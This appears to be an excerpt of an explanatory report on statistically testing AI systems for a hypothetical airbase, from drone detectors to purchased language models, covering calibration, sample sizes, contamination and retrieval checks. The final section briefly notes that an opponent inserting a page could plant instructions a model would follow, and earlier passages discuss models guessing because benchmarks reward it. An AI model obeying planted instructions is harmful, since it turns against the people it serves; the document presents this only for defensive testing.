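Testers run the check on familiar and unfamiliar images and compare the scores. They usually summarise the results with the area under the ROC curve, which equals the chance that a random unfamiliar image gets a higher score than a random familiar one. Testers should also report the share of unfamiliar images flagged at the threshold the base will use, since the area averages performance over all thresholds and may be high even if the check performs poorly at that one.

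Both figures depend on the unfamiliar images the testers chose. In an invented test with the 1% limit on false alarms, the results might be:

| Unfamiliar images | Share flagged |
|---|---|
| Street scenes | 99% |
| Kites and balloons | 70% |
| Fixed-wing drones | 35% |
| Four-rotor drones in light snow | 15% |

A developer who tested on equal numbers of the first two kinds could report that the check flags about 85% of unfamiliar images, while testing on the last two would give 25%. The TAID Working Group lists the ability to identify unfamiliar data as a measure of reliability, but does not specify which data to use. At the airbase, the testers should start with the gaps in their coverage table, such as snow and fixed-wing drones, and withhold at least one kind from the developer so that nobody can tune the check to it.

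The testers also need the detector's own error rate on each kind of image. Zhou and colleagues note that a shift in the data doesn't always harm performance, and they train their second model to predict errors instead of unfamiliarity. If the detector still finds 95% of four-rotor drones in light snow, flagging only 15% of them, as in the table, is harmless, and flagging more would only give the guards extra work. But flagging only 35% of fixed-wing drones is a serious weakness if the detector misses most of them.

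### False alarms when unfamiliar inputs are rare

If a share *r* of inputs is unfamiliar, and the check flags a share *d* of those and a share *f* of the familiar ones, then:

share of flags that are right = rd / (rd + (1 − r)f)

Suppose 10 of 10,000 sightings are unfamiliar, and the check flags 90% of them along with 5% of the familiar ones. It raises 9 correct flags and about 500 false ones, so fewer than 2% of the flags are correct. A stricter threshold that flags 60% of unfamiliar sightings and 0.1% of familiar ones would raise 6 correct flags and about 10 false ones. About 38% of the flags would then be correct, but the check would miss 4 unfamiliar sightings instead of 1. The area under the ROC curve is the same for both thresholds, so it cannot help the base choose between them.

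The requirement should limit false flags per day or per sighting, rather than per image. A camera that delivers ten images a second produces 864,000 a day, so a 1% false-alarm rate per image would mean 8,640 false flags a day, although many would come from consecutive images of the same bird.

### Handing doubtful cases to a person

A model that abstains gives no answer when it is too uncertain and passes the case to a person. It might abstain when its confidence score is below a minimum, when its prediction set contains both labels, or when the check for unfamiliar inputs flags the input. The base would probably need both the minimum score and the check, because an unfamiliar object can get a high confidence score.

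A risk-coverage curve shows what a minimum score achieves. "Coverage" here has a third meaning, the share of cases the model answers itself, and "risk" is the share of those answers that are wrong. Testers compute both at every possible minimum score. The 1,000 outputs from the earlier reliability table, grouped by their mean scores, give three points on the curve:

| Cases the model answers | Share answered | Wrong answers | Risk | Cases for the guards |
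|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 201 | 20% | 0 |
| Groups at 0.80 and 0.95 | 80% | 125 | 16% | 200 |
| Group at 0.95 only | 50% | 50 | 10% | 500 |

If the scores ranked the outputs perfectly, the model could answer 799 cases without error, whereas with random scores the risk would stay at 20% however many cases it declined to answer. The curve depends only on the ranking, so for a detector with two labels, rescaling the scores with a single temperature doesn't change the curve. Testers therefore need to measure calibration separately.

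The curve leaves out errors on the cases the detector passes to the guards. Of the 500 passed on in the last row, the detector would have been right on 349, or 70%. Suppose the guards get 80% of them right. Their 100 errors and the detector's 50 give the whole system an error rate of 15%, compared with 10% on the curve. If the guards are right only 65% of the time, perhaps because the pictures are just as ambiguous to them, the total is 225 errors, more than the 201 the detector would have made by answering everything. Testers can find out how accurate the guards are only by giving real guards the cases that the detector would pass on.

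They must also measure the workload. If the 1,000 outputs represent one day and each case takes a guard 30 seconds, 500 cases take more than four hours. If a third of them arrive in the two hours around dusk, they take up about 83 of those 120 minutes. A drone flying at 20 metres a second covers 600 metres while the guard looks at the picture, so a correct answer may come too late. Darling and colleagues warn that frequent false alarms make operators less vigilant, enough that they may ignore real threats. Guards may therefore be more accurate in a short trial than in their third month of night shifts.

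An operational test should record the number of cases per hour, the busiest hour, the time to each decision, and the guards' accuracy early and late in a shift. Testers should report these for each light level and type of weather, along with the detector's risk on the cases it answers. In snow, the detector might refer so many cases to the guards that they would do better to watch the sky themselves. It might also refer very few and be wrong about many of the rest. A curve drawn from summer flights would not reveal either problem.

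## Deciding how much testing is enough

Live flights are expensive, so the drone detector's testers need to know before the trial how many to book. The number depends mainly on how far the detector's true performance exceeds the requirement and how similar the flights are to each other.

### Putting an interval on a detection rate

In a hypothetical trial, a detector catches 185 of 200 drone approaches, or 92.5%, and the requirement is 90%. To check whether the detector meets the requirement, the testers can compute a Wilson interval, which is the range of true detection rates that fit the result reasonably well.

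If the true rate were *p*, the expected number of detections in *n* approaches would be np, with a standard deviation of √(np(1 − p)). *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (2026) derives the interval by keeping every *p* for which the observed count lies within *z* standard deviations of np. For 95% confidence, *z* is 1.96. At a true rate of 88%, the testers would expect 176 detections with a standard deviation of 4.6, so 185 is just within the limit. Solving for both ends gives the formula:

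interval = [ p̂ + z²/(2n) ± z √( p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/(4n²) ) ] / (1 + z²/n)

Here p̂ is the observed rate. For 185 of 200, the interval runs from 88.0% to 95.4%. It includes rates below 90%, so the trial has not shown that the detector meets the requirement. A detector with a true rate of exactly 90% would catch at least 185 of 200 in about one trial in seven.

Many reports use a simpler formula, the Wald interval, which is p̂ ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n). It works badly for high rates and small samples. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, gives the example of a program that finds 88% of 30 cases, for which the Wald interval is 76% to nearly 100% and the Wilson interval is 72% to 96%. If a detector caught 20 drones out of 20, the Wald interval would run from 100% to 100%, while the Wilson interval would start at 84%. *Position*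 (2025), a paper on testing language models, argues against this simpler kind of interval for tests with fewer than a few hundred cases.

### How many approaches would settle the question

Hong, Lim and Bae (2026), in *Beyond Point Estimates*, treat a requirement as a hypothesis test. The testers start by assuming that the true rate is 90% or less, and drop that assumption only if the lower end of a one-sided interval is above 90%. A one-sided 95% interval uses a *z* of 1.645, because the testers don't need an upper limit. If the observed rate stays at 92.5%, which is 2.5 points above the requirement, the normal approximation gives:

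n = 1.645² × 0.925 × 0.075 / 0.025² ≈ 300 independent approaches

The choice of interval changes the answer considerably:

| Interval whose lower end must reach 90% | Approaches needed at an observed 92.5% |
|---|---|
| One-sided 95%, normal approximation | 300 |
| One-sided 95%, Wilson | 390 |
| Two-sided 95%, Wilson | 553 |

The contract should therefore name the formula as well as the confidence level.

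Even with 390 approaches, a detector with a true rate of 92.5% would fail about half the time, because its observed rate would fall below 92.5%. For an 80% chance of passing with the one-sided Wilson interval, it would need about 820 approaches. A detector with a true rate of 95% would need only about 190. Developers who want a short test therefore have a good reason to build in a margin above the requirement.

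### When 200 images are worth 54

These calculations assume independent results. If the 200 results are images from 20 flights, with ten images each, they contain less information, just as a tracker's successive images do. The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures how closely results from the same flight agree. It is 0 if images from the same flight are no more alike in their results than images from different flights, and 1 if all the images from a flight succeed or fail together. The design effect shows how much the correlation inflates the variance of the score:

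design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

effective sample = n / design effect

With *m* = 10 images per flight and ρ = 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7, and the effective sample size is 200/3.7, or about 54. The interval for the same 92.5% widens to about 82–97%.

Taking more images from the same flights hardly helps. With 250 images from each of the 20 flights, and a correlation of 0.3 between images from the same flight, the testers would have 5,000 images but an effective sample of only 66. The effective sample could never exceed 20/0.3, or about 67, however many images they took. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) gives a medical example in which 600 segments of brain recordings, in groups of 20 with a correlation of 0.6, are equivalent to about 48 independent segments. It advises researchers to treat the number of independent units as the main sample size, since they rarely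 know the correlation precisely.

Real correlations can be much higher. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026) tests language models on industrial maintenance with questions generated from a set of rules, about 45 per rule. The correlation among questions from the same rule averaged 0.9, so the design effect was about 40. Correcting for it widened the margin of error from 1.2 percentage points to 7.5.

Testers can also estimate the uncertainty directly from the differences between flights, as Hong and colleagues do. For a detection rate, the standard error is:

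√( Σ (dᵢ − mᵢp̂)² ) / n

Here dᵢ is the number of detections in flight *i* and mᵢ is the number of images. Suppose six of the 15 missed images came from one flight, four from another, three from a third and one each from two more. The standard error is then 3.6 points, whereas the formula for independent images gives 1.9. The square of the ratio of these errors is 3.7, the same design effect as before, but the testers did not have to assume a value for ρ.

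This method relies on having many flights, but there are only 20. Anglin's simulations showed that an accurate interval needs a correction for the number of groups as well as for the effective sample. With 20 flights, this means replacing 1.96 with about 2.09, which lowers the bottom of the Wilson interval from 82% to 81%. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) adds that putting an effective sample into a formula for independent results is only a first approximation, and recommends a statistical model in which the success rate varies between groups.

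Counting one result per approach, as the example contract does, removes the correlation between images, but approaches on the same day still share the weather, the light and often the pilot. If the team flies 20 approaches a day and ρ within a day is 0.1, the design effect is 2.9, and an effective sample of 300 requires 870 approaches over 44 days. At five approaches a day, the design effect falls to 1.4, and the team needs 420 approaches over 84 days. The better plan depends on whether flights or days cost more.

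### Tests that allow no failures

A shorter kind of test requires the detector to succeed every time. If its true rate is *R*, the chance of *n* successes in a row is Rⁿ. The test shows a rate of at least *R* with 95% confidence once Rⁿ is 0.05 or less:

| Successes in a row | Detection rate shown with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 29 | 90% |
| 59 | 95% |
| 299 | 99% |
| 2,995 | 99.9% |

A test of 29 flights takes far less flying than one of 390, but only a very good detector is likely to pass it. A detector with a true detection rate of 92.5% would complete 29 detections in a row about one time in ten, and one with a true rate of 98% would do so a little more than half the time.

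The last two rows show why live testing can rarely rule out severe failures. If the base could tolerate a fault in at most one approach in 1,000, the team would have to fly 2,995 approaches without seeing it. At 20 a day, that would take 150 days, and nobody could change the detector during that time. The approaches would also have to be independent and typical of real attacks. If the fault occurs only in a condition that makes up one approach in 500, such as a fixed-wing drone in front of a low sun, 300 randomly chosen flights would more likely than not include no example of that condition.

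Testers cannot make up for having too few tests by extrapolating from ordinary errors. The Department of Defense notes in its guidebook that the errors of learned models often do not become steadily rarer as they get larger, as they would on a bell curve, and that extreme errors are not unusual, especially for inputs far from the centre of the training data. To find these failures with an affordable number of flights, testers have to look for them deliberately.

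### Choosing which conditions to fly

A designed experiment changes several factors at once according to a plan, so that testers can use every flight to estimate the effect of every factor. Suppose they want to measure the effects of light, range, background and drone type, with two levels of each, and can fly 80 approaches. If they change one factor at a time from a starting condition, they have five groups of 16 approaches and measure each effect by comparing one group of 16 with another. If they instead fly all 16 combinations five times each, they can compare 40 approaches with 40 for every factor. Changing one factor at a time would take 200 approaches to be as precise.

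Changing one factor at a time can also miss failures caused by a combination. In a hypothetical case, the detector catches 95% of drones at either short or long range by day and at short range at dusk, but only 55% at long range at dusk. Testers who start from short range by day and change one factor at a time would conclude that neither dusk nor distance matters. Testing all four combinations would reveal the problem. With more factors and levels, testers can fly a selection of combinations that still includes every pair of levels from any two factors.

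The team should also randomise the order of the flights as far as daylight allows. If all the snow flights come after a technician has refocused the camera, the team cannot separate the effect of the snow from the effect of the refocusing. *A Review of and Best Practices for Comparing Machine Learning Models* (Williams, 2026) distinguishes fixed factors, whose specific values are of interest to the experimenter, from random factors, which represent a larger population. At the airbase, light and range are fixed factors, while the pilot and the day are random ones. A trial with one pilot gives no information about how results vary between pilots, even if that pilot flies 300 approaches.

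Adaptive sampling suits the search for weak points because the team uses each result to choose the next flight. In the earlier example, the detection rate fell to 60% at 1,000 metres but was much higher at 500 and 1,500. After finding that drop, the team would fly at 750 and 1,250 metres to find its edges. When there are several factors, software can fit a statistical model that predicts the miss rate in untested conditions and estimates the uncertainty of each prediction. The software then proposes flights where the predicted miss rate is high or very uncertain. Most of these statistical models assume that nearby conditions give similar results, which may not be true of the learned model under test, so the team should keep some flights for conditions chosen at random.

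Results from the search should not count towards the average detection rate. If 50 search flights produce 25 misses, adding them to the 200 planned approaches would lower the rate from 92.5% to 84%, only because the team went looking for failures.

Searching for failures is much cheaper on stored images. MIT Lincoln Laboratory (2021), which studied AI testing for the Pentagon, recommends plotting performance against the size of a disturbance, such as blur or image noise, to see whether it declines gradually or collapses. Testers should do this for both random disturbances and the worst ones an optimisation program can find. The laboratory also advises repeating the test with real disturbances where possible, because changing the pixels may not reproduce anything that happens in front of the camera.

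Official advice on planning tests of AI-enabled systems is still developing. The Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre that works for the Pentagon, has been drafting *Practical Strategies for Design and Execution of Test and Evaluation of AI Enabled Systems*. The audience at a 2026 forum could comment on the latest version, according to the International Test and Evaluation Association's *Agenda & Bios* for the event. Along with NASA and the Pentagon's operational test office, the institute also helps to run the American Statistical Association's *DATAWorks*, a workshop on statistical test design for defence and aerospace.

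### Combining simulation with live flights

Simulated approaches are cheap, so testers may want to count them towards the total. Bayesian methods offer a formal way to do this. Testers express what they believe before the live trial as a probability distribution, called a prior, and update it with the live results. AFIT, the US Air Force's graduate school of technology, lists developmental test data, older systems and expert opinion among the possible sources of priors.

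In a hypothetical example, the detector catches 950 of 1,000 simulated drones but only 43 of 50 real ones. The testers can give each simulated approach a weight between 0 and 1 and add the weighted counts to the live ones. (The estimates below also include one notional success and one notional failure, which represent having no opinion beforehand.)

| Weight of a simulated approach | Equivalent number of live approaches | Estimated detection rate | 95% interval |
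|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 85% | 74% to 93% |
| 0.05 | 50 | 90% | 83% to 95% |
| 1 | 1,000 | 94% | 93% to 96% |

If the simulated results are given full weight, the detection rate appears to be comfortably above 90%, although the detector missed seven of the 50 real drones. The interval is narrow because the calculation treats simulated and real approaches as having the same detection rate. The live flights contradict that assumption, because a detector with a true rate of 95% would miss seven or more of 50 drones only about one time in 80. Giving the simulated results a low weight makes the estimate less certain but does not remove the bias, since they still raise the estimated rate. The testers should set the weight before the live trial and publish the live-only result beside the pooled one.

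A second method measures the simulator's error. The testers simulate the same 50 approaches they flew. If the detector catches 47 in simulation and 43 in reality, they subtract 8 points from the simulated rate of 95% and get 87%. This assumes the error is also 8 points in conditions nobody has flown. The correction makes the estimate more precise only if the simulator predicts well which individual drones the detector will miss. If the detector caught six drones only in simulation and two only in reality, the margin of error would be about 11 points, slightly worse than the 10 points from the live flights alone.

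Defence researchers favour combining evidence but acknowledge these problems. *Digital Transformation in Test and Evaluation* (Freeman, Kerr and colleagues, 2023) describes the development of Bayesian methods that draw on contractor, developmental and operational tests as well as simulation. It also finds that engineers still struggle to quantify a simulation's epistemic uncertainty and to separate errors in the simulation from uncertainty about its inputs. *Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems* (Seif, Sonanis and colleagues, 2024) calls for measuring both the difference between simulated and real tests and its effect on performance, and says that general methods for combining sources still need adapting to learned models. For now, simulation is more useful for choosing which flight tests to run than for reducing their number.

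### Retrained versions

Because training is partly random, a test result applies only to the version tested. Seif and colleagues list the sources of this randomness, such as the starting values of the parameters, the order of the examples and differences between software versions. Williams distinguishes how well one trained model performs from how well the models produced by the same training process perform. The second matters if the base expects an update every few months.

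To estimate how well a retrained version will perform, the developer has to train several versions. In a hypothetical test on the same 400 approaches, five versions detect 94%, 92%, 93%, 88% and 93% of the drones. The mean is 92% and the standard deviation is 2.3 points, some of which comes from chance in the test. A rough 95% range for a sixth version is 85% to 99%, so the base should not assume that an update will meet the requirement. If the developer delivers the version that scored 94%, some of its lead is probably luck, and the testers should score it again on new approaches.

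Even without an update, the delivered model may differ from the one the developer checked. The Department of Defense's guidebook says that once developers have chosen the settings, they usually train the model one last time on the training and validation data combined. Testers should therefore score the final version.

The National Academies committee says that a model retrained in operational conditions needs regression testing, which checks that an update has not made the model worse. It warns that performance can change significantly with every update. Repeating the whole flight trial after each update would be impractical, but testers can run the old and new versions on the same recordings. Using the same recordings removes the variation caused by some approaches being harder than others.

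For example, the old version detects 185 of 200 recorded approaches and the new one detects 188. The new version catches seven drones that the old one missed and misses four that the old one caught. Williams prefers Bayesian methods for comparing models but also describes a standard significance test for this case, McNemar's test. It uses only the approaches on which the versions disagree:

(|7 − 4| − 1)² / (7 + 4) = 0.36

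The result would have to exceed 3.84 to show a difference at the usual 5% level, so the recordings have not shown that the new version is better. But the base may only need to know that the new version is not much worse. Hong and colleagues describe a noninferiority test for this, in which the testers choose the largest acceptable loss in advance. Here the difference is +1.5 points, and the lower end of its one-sided 95% interval is −1.2. If the base had set a limit of 2 points, the update would pass. If each version had faced a separate set of 200 approaches, the lower end would have been −2.6 and the update would have failed.

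### Using the same test set again

Reusing one test set inflates scores even if the developer never sees the images. Suppose a developer submits ten versions of a detector, each with a true detection rate of 90%, has them scored on the same 200 approaches, and keeps the best. Chance alone gives each score a standard deviation of 2.1 percentage points. If the versions' errors were independent, the best of ten would score about 93% on average, and the best of 50 about 95%. If each version had a 5% chance of passing by luck, there would be a 40% chance that at least one of the ten passed. Real versions of one detector tend to fail on the same approaches, which reduces the effect but does not remove it.

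When the developer runs the evaluation, MIT Lincoln Laboratory considers it best practice to use a completely new test set for every test event. Where that is too expensive, it suggests either giving the developer unlabelled images and scoring the answers, or requiring the developer to deliver the model so that the testers can run it themselves. The second option is safer for the drone detector, because a developer with the images could label them and train on them. The laboratory also recommends asking developers to predict their score in advance. If they predict 97% from their own data and the detector scores 88%, it has probably overfitted.

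A withheld set that grows with each round also helps the testers check whether the developer has tuned the detector to the old test set. In a hypothetical second round, they add 100 new approaches to the original 200. The updated detector scores 97% on the old approaches, up from 92%, but only 88% on the new ones. The new approaches may be harder, so the testers run the previous version on them too. If it also scores 88%, the update produced no measured improvement on the new approaches. The developer has then probably tuned the detector to the old test set, and the testers should base their verdict on the new approaches. With only 100 of them, the 95% interval runs from about 80% to 93%, so the testers will need more flights to determine whether the detector meets the 90% requirement.

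## When the training data cannot be inspected

The drone detector's contract gives testers its images, parameters and raw scores. Testers usually get none of these for a purchased general-purpose language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to answer whatever a user types. The supplier keeps the training data secret, often withholds the probabilities behind each answer, and may replace the model every few months. The model answers in free text, so a question can have many right answers, and testers have no short list of labels to check them against.

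Suppose the airbase buys such a model to summarise each night's alarms for the commander and to answer questions about the alarm log and the base's procedures. (All figures for this model are invented.) The Department of Defense's test manual excludes generative AI, so the testers have to design their own test procedure.

### How far armed forces use these models

The Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, its generative AI platform, in December 2025 with a version of Google's Gemini, and added versions of ChatGPT and Grok on 31 August 2026. By then more than 1.7 million of its 3 million personnel had used the platform, according to the Department of War. That figure counts people, not how often they use the models or for what. The two new models may handle sensitive but unclassified information. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access to ChatGPT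 and Grok*, cites a person familiar with uses at OpenAI who pointed to routine paperwork in personnel, logistics and contracting.

Use on classified networks is also growing. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft (DefenseScoop, 2026). A spokesperson told Breaking Defense (2026) that some were already on contract and others were still settling the details. According to War on the Rocks, US Central Command used Anthropic's Claude, through the Maven Smart System, to generate and rank about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of Operation Epic Fury. The article does not report how many of the targets were wrong.

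A military unit can also lose access to a model for reasons unrelated to its performance. In February 2026, Anthropic refused to lift its limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and in March the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. An appeals court upheld the designation in September, according to Business Today's *Despite Pentagon blacklist, Anthropic expands US government AI deal*. DefenseScoop reports that the dispute derailed plans to add Claude to GenAI.mil. A unit that has to change suppliers must test the new model from the start.

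### The 30-day rule

In its January 2026 strategy, the Department of War told its Chief Digital and AI Office to agree a delivery schedule with suppliers that "enables the latest models to be deployed within 30 days of public release". This is to be a primary criterion in future model purchases. The wording requires only that deployment be possible within 30 days, although War on the Rocks describes the rule as a requirement to adopt new models in that time. An official who waited for test results would not obviously break the rule.

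New suppliers have taken much longer to arrive. OpenAI announced ChatGPT for the platform on 9 February 2026 (*Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil*, 2026), and users got it 203 days later. An update from a supplier already on the platform could be far quicker.

The president's national security directive of June 2026 adds to the pressure. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) describes rapid onboarding of advanced models from several suppliers. Officials had 120 days to update their purchasing procedures, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that the directive brings testing in-house, whereas the Biden administration relied on voluntary tests through a civilian standards body. War on the Rocks objects that the directive also calls for assurance but provides no money for it and names no office to do it.

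Thirty days is enough for a useful test of the airbase's assistant if the questions are written before the new model exists. Two experts who each spend three minutes per answer can mark 300 answers in a total of 30 hours, but writing 300 good questions and checking the answers could take months. A month is much harder to justify for more dangerous uses. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, argues that testing and risk assessment normally take far longer than the Pentagon's early deals with AI companies allowed, and that commercial models would probably fall short of the usual thresholds for critical military systems.

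### Token probabilities and stated confidence

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it computes a raw score for every token in its vocabulary, converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, and picks one. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

P(answer) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

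An answer's probability is the product of its token probabilities, so three tokens at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95 give 0.68. Long answers score low even if each token has a high probability. For example, 20 tokens at 0.95 each give 0.36. Engineers often correct for length by taking the *n*-th root for an answer of *n* tokens, which gives 0.88 for the short answer and 0.95 for the long one.

Even after this correction, each probability applies to only one wording of an answer. If the model gives "fixed-wing" a probability of 0.40 and "a drone with fixed wings" 0.35, the shared meaning has a probability of 0.75, but the testers would see 0.40. They can avoid this problem by asking questions with one-token answers, such as yes or no, but they still need a supplier that releases the probabilities.

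Without token probabilities, the simplest option is to ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage. The model generates this percentage as text, so it may not match the probabilities that produced the answer. Even so, in 2023 Tian and colleagues found that, for models trained on human feedback, stated percentages were usually better calibrated than token probabilities, often halving the calibration error. In 2024 Xiong and colleagues found that models tended to be overconfident, with most of their stated figures between 80% and 100%.

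Testers can check these percentages against known answers, as they can a detector's scores. If the stated confidence is too high, the commander should not see it until someone corrects it.

### Agreement between repeated answers

Testers can also ask the same question ten times, in a fresh conversation each time, and count how many answers agree. The result depends on the sampling temperature. As the temperature approaches zero, the model nearly always picks the most probable token, so the answers agree whether or not they are right. The test plan should fix the temperature.

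The Air Force Personnel Center article *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options* suggests that users of the department's AI system can get a "first, second and third opinion" from its three models. Agreement among the models is weaker evidence than it appears, because their suppliers train on much of the same public text. If each model is wrong on 10% of questions and the errors are independent, all three are wrong on one question in 1,000. If 5% of questions concern a common misconception that all three have learned, all three are wrong on at least 50 in 1,000.

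Semantic entropy turns agreement into a measure of uncertainty that ignores differences in wording. Farquhar and colleagues tested it in *Nature* in 2024. The simplest version needs only the text of the answers:

1. The testers ask the model the same question several times, say ten.
2. A second language model compares the answers in pairs. Two answers go in the same group if each implies the other.
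3. The testers compute each group's share of the answers, pₖ.
4. They compute the entropy of the shares, H = −Σ pₖ log₂ pₖ.

Suppose the commander asks what set off the alarm at 02:40, and the ten answers fall into three groups:

| Meaning | Answers | Share | −p log₂ p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-wing drone | 7 | 0.7 | 0.360 |
| Four-rotor drone | 2 | 0.2 | 0.464 |
| Balloon | 1 | 0.1 | 0.332 |
| Total | 10 | 1.0 | 1.16 bits |

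The entropy would be 0 if all ten answers meant the same and 3.32 bits if all ten differed in meaning. Without the grouping step, seven wordings of "fixed-wing drone" would count as seven different answers. Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, Farquhar and colleagues found that a wrong answer had higher semantic entropy than a right one 79% of the time, compared with 69% for entropy without grouping.

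Semantic entropy cannot detect an error that the model makes consistently. If a guard logged the wrong drone type, all ten answers would repeat the mistake and the entropy would be zero. The same happens when the model has learned a false statement from its training text. Farquhar and colleagues designed the measure for arbitrary errors, which change from one attempt to the next, and do not claim that it detects consistent ones.

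Ten answers are also a small sample. Even when all ten agree, the 95% interval for the share of answers with that meaning extends down to about 72%. High entropy may be harmless if the question has several right answers. The second model can also group answers wrongly, for instance by putting "about 20 drones" and "19 drones" in separate groups.

Testers need to split longer texts into individual statements. If a summary of the night contains 12 statements, each with an independent 97% chance of being right, the summary has about a 30% chance of containing at least one error. Testers can turn each statement into a question and compute the entropy for each one separately. None of these measures detects an alarm that the summary left out, so testers must also compare the summary with the log.

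### Why training can make a model sound too sure

Developers first pretrain a language model to predict the next token in a large collection of text. They score its predictions by log loss, which rewards accurate probabilities. In post-training, they reward answers that people or automatic graders prefer, which no longer favours accurate probabilities. The GPT-4 Technical Report (OpenAI, 2023) shows that the model's expected calibration error on multiple-choice questions rose from 0.007 after pretraining to 0.074 after post-training. Testers who receive the token probabilities may be able to correct some of this error with temperature scaling.

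Kalai and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, argued in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that common tests make matters worse. Most benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that guesses can only gain, so developers who compete on these scores end up with models that guess. OpenAI illustrated this with two of its own models on a set of short factual questions. The last column subtracts a point for each error:

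| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | −51 |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | −4 |

o4-mini does slightly better on the usual score but gives nearly three times as many wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model a confidence threshold *t* and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each error. With a threshold of 75%, the deduction is 3 points, so answering raises the expected score only if the chance of being right exceeds 75%. The airbase's testers can adopt this at no cost and set the threshold according to how much harm a wrong answer would do. The argument explains why a model guesses, but changing the scoring does not by itself enable a model to recognise which answers are doubtful.

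The same paper links a model's errors on facts that follow no pattern, such as people's birthdays, to how often those facts appear in the training text. If a fifth of them appear only once, a model that has only been pretrained should get at least about a fifth of all such facts wrong. Facts about a particular airbase may not appear in the text at all.

Published error rates say little about current models. War on the Rocks cites HalluLens, a benchmark on which models gave false answers to roughly 27 to 85% of short factual questions and invented details about things that don't exist up to 94% of the time. But HalluLens dates from early 2025, and the models it tested are now old. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions from the same year, asks for a confidence figure with each answer, and the models in its original comparison had calibration errors above 70 percentage points.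 The exam kept only questions that leading models had got wrong, which made overconfidence look worse than it would be in ordinary use. The Department of War's release on Grok in August 2026 lists reasoning modes and workspaces but no error rate or calibration figure. The base therefore has to measure the version it receives.

### What supplier documents can replace

The Pentagon's October 2026 contract guidance gives buyers some access to information. MeriTalk reports that suppliers may have to provide model documentation and a way for users to report faulty outputs. For riskier uses, officials may also ask about training, evaluations and safeguards. Each part of the department can adapt these terms, so the airbase would have to ask for what it needs.

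The most useful items are the training data's end date, the languages and kinds of sources they include, the supplier's test results, and the version number. Testers would know from the end date that the assistant would have no information about a drone that appeared later, unless someone supplied a document on it. The contract should also require the supplier to give notice before changing the version and to keep the old version available while the testers compare the two.

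Documents of this kind cannot show how many errors the training text contains or how well it covers a particular subject. The test results come from the model's seller, which also chose the questions. War on the Rocks criticises the Pentagon for relying on suppliers' benchmarks instead of owning its methods and equipment.

### Whether the model has already seen the questions

A high benchmark score may reflect memory, because published test questions often end up in the text that suppliers collect from the internet. This is called contamination, and it is the language-model version of leakage between training and test images. Testers have several ways to look for it:

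| Check | What it requires | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Search the training text for long runs of words from the test | The supplier's cooperation | Reworded or translated questions |
| Give the model half of a question and see if it completes the rest word for word | Text output only | Questions it learned without memorising the wording |
| Compare the probability of the questions in their published order with that of shuffled orders | Token probabilities | Copies in a different order |
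| Compare scores on published questions and on new ones of equal difficulty | Newly written questions | Effects smaller than the margin of error |

Oren and colleagues proposed the third check in 2023. If the model never saw the file, the published order has only a 1% chance of being more probable than all 99 shuffled versions. Zhang and colleagues applied the fourth check in 2024 by writing roughly 1,200 new school mathematics problems to match a well-known public set. Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems than on the public ones, but the leading models showed little sign of a drop.

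Suppose the assistant gets 90% of 200 published questions right but only 78% of 200 new ones. The gap is 12 points, with a 95% interval of about 5 to 19, so chance is unlikely to explain it. But the new questions may be harder. To find out, the testers can give both sets to people who have seen neither, or to an older model whose training ended before the published set appeared. A check that finds nothing does not prove that the questions were absent from the training data.

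### Writing fresh questions for the mission

New questions that are withheld from the supplier are the closest equivalent to the detector's independent test dataset. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reports that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology has started to grade models in selected areas on data it provides only for that purpose. The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* argues for benchmarks that match military missions, partly because they would screen out weak systems before purchase.

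The airbase's testers would take their questions from those that guards and commanders ask, and sort them by subject, as they sorted the drone images by light and range. Some questions, such as one about a drone that does not exist, should have no answer in the log or the procedures, so that the only right response is to say that no answer is available. Others should repeat a question in different words, because users will phrase it differently. Two experts should independently mark a sample of the answers. If a third language model marks the rest, the testers need to measure how often it disagrees with the experts.

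Such a test measures the error rate directly, with an interval, for one version of the model and one set of tasks. It does not justify confidence in the model on subjects the questions leave out. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that the military version of ChatGPT keeps users' data inside its own environment and does not use them for training. This lowers the risk that the questions leak to the supplier. Testing the same model through an ordinary public account could expose all the questions.

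### Checking the documents a system retrieves

Many military AI assistants search a collection of documents for passages related to a question, then give the model both the passages and the question, so its answer does not depend on its training data alone. The Army's Staff Sgt. Star, which tells recruiters which waiver an applicant needs, draws on a curated set of approved guidance, according to MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*. Testers can inspect such a collection even when the model's training data are closed.

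Most of the checks on the drone images have a counterpart here. The testers confirm where each document came from, remove superseded versions, look for documents that contradict each other, and control who can add or alter files. An opponent who could insert a page might plant false facts, or instructions that the model would follow. To check coverage, the testers count how many of a list of real questions they can answer from the collection. GovCIO Media & Research's *AI’s Role in National Security Hinges on Data Quality* quotes Raj Dasgupta of the Naval Research Laboratory, who regards data of unknown quality as the main difficulty, since users can discard data they know to be bad. MeriTalk's *DOD Officials Detail Push to Make Data Ready for Mission AI* reports that the Defense Logistics Agency is trying to settle on a single authoritative source for its supply data, so that staff need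 not consult several systems.

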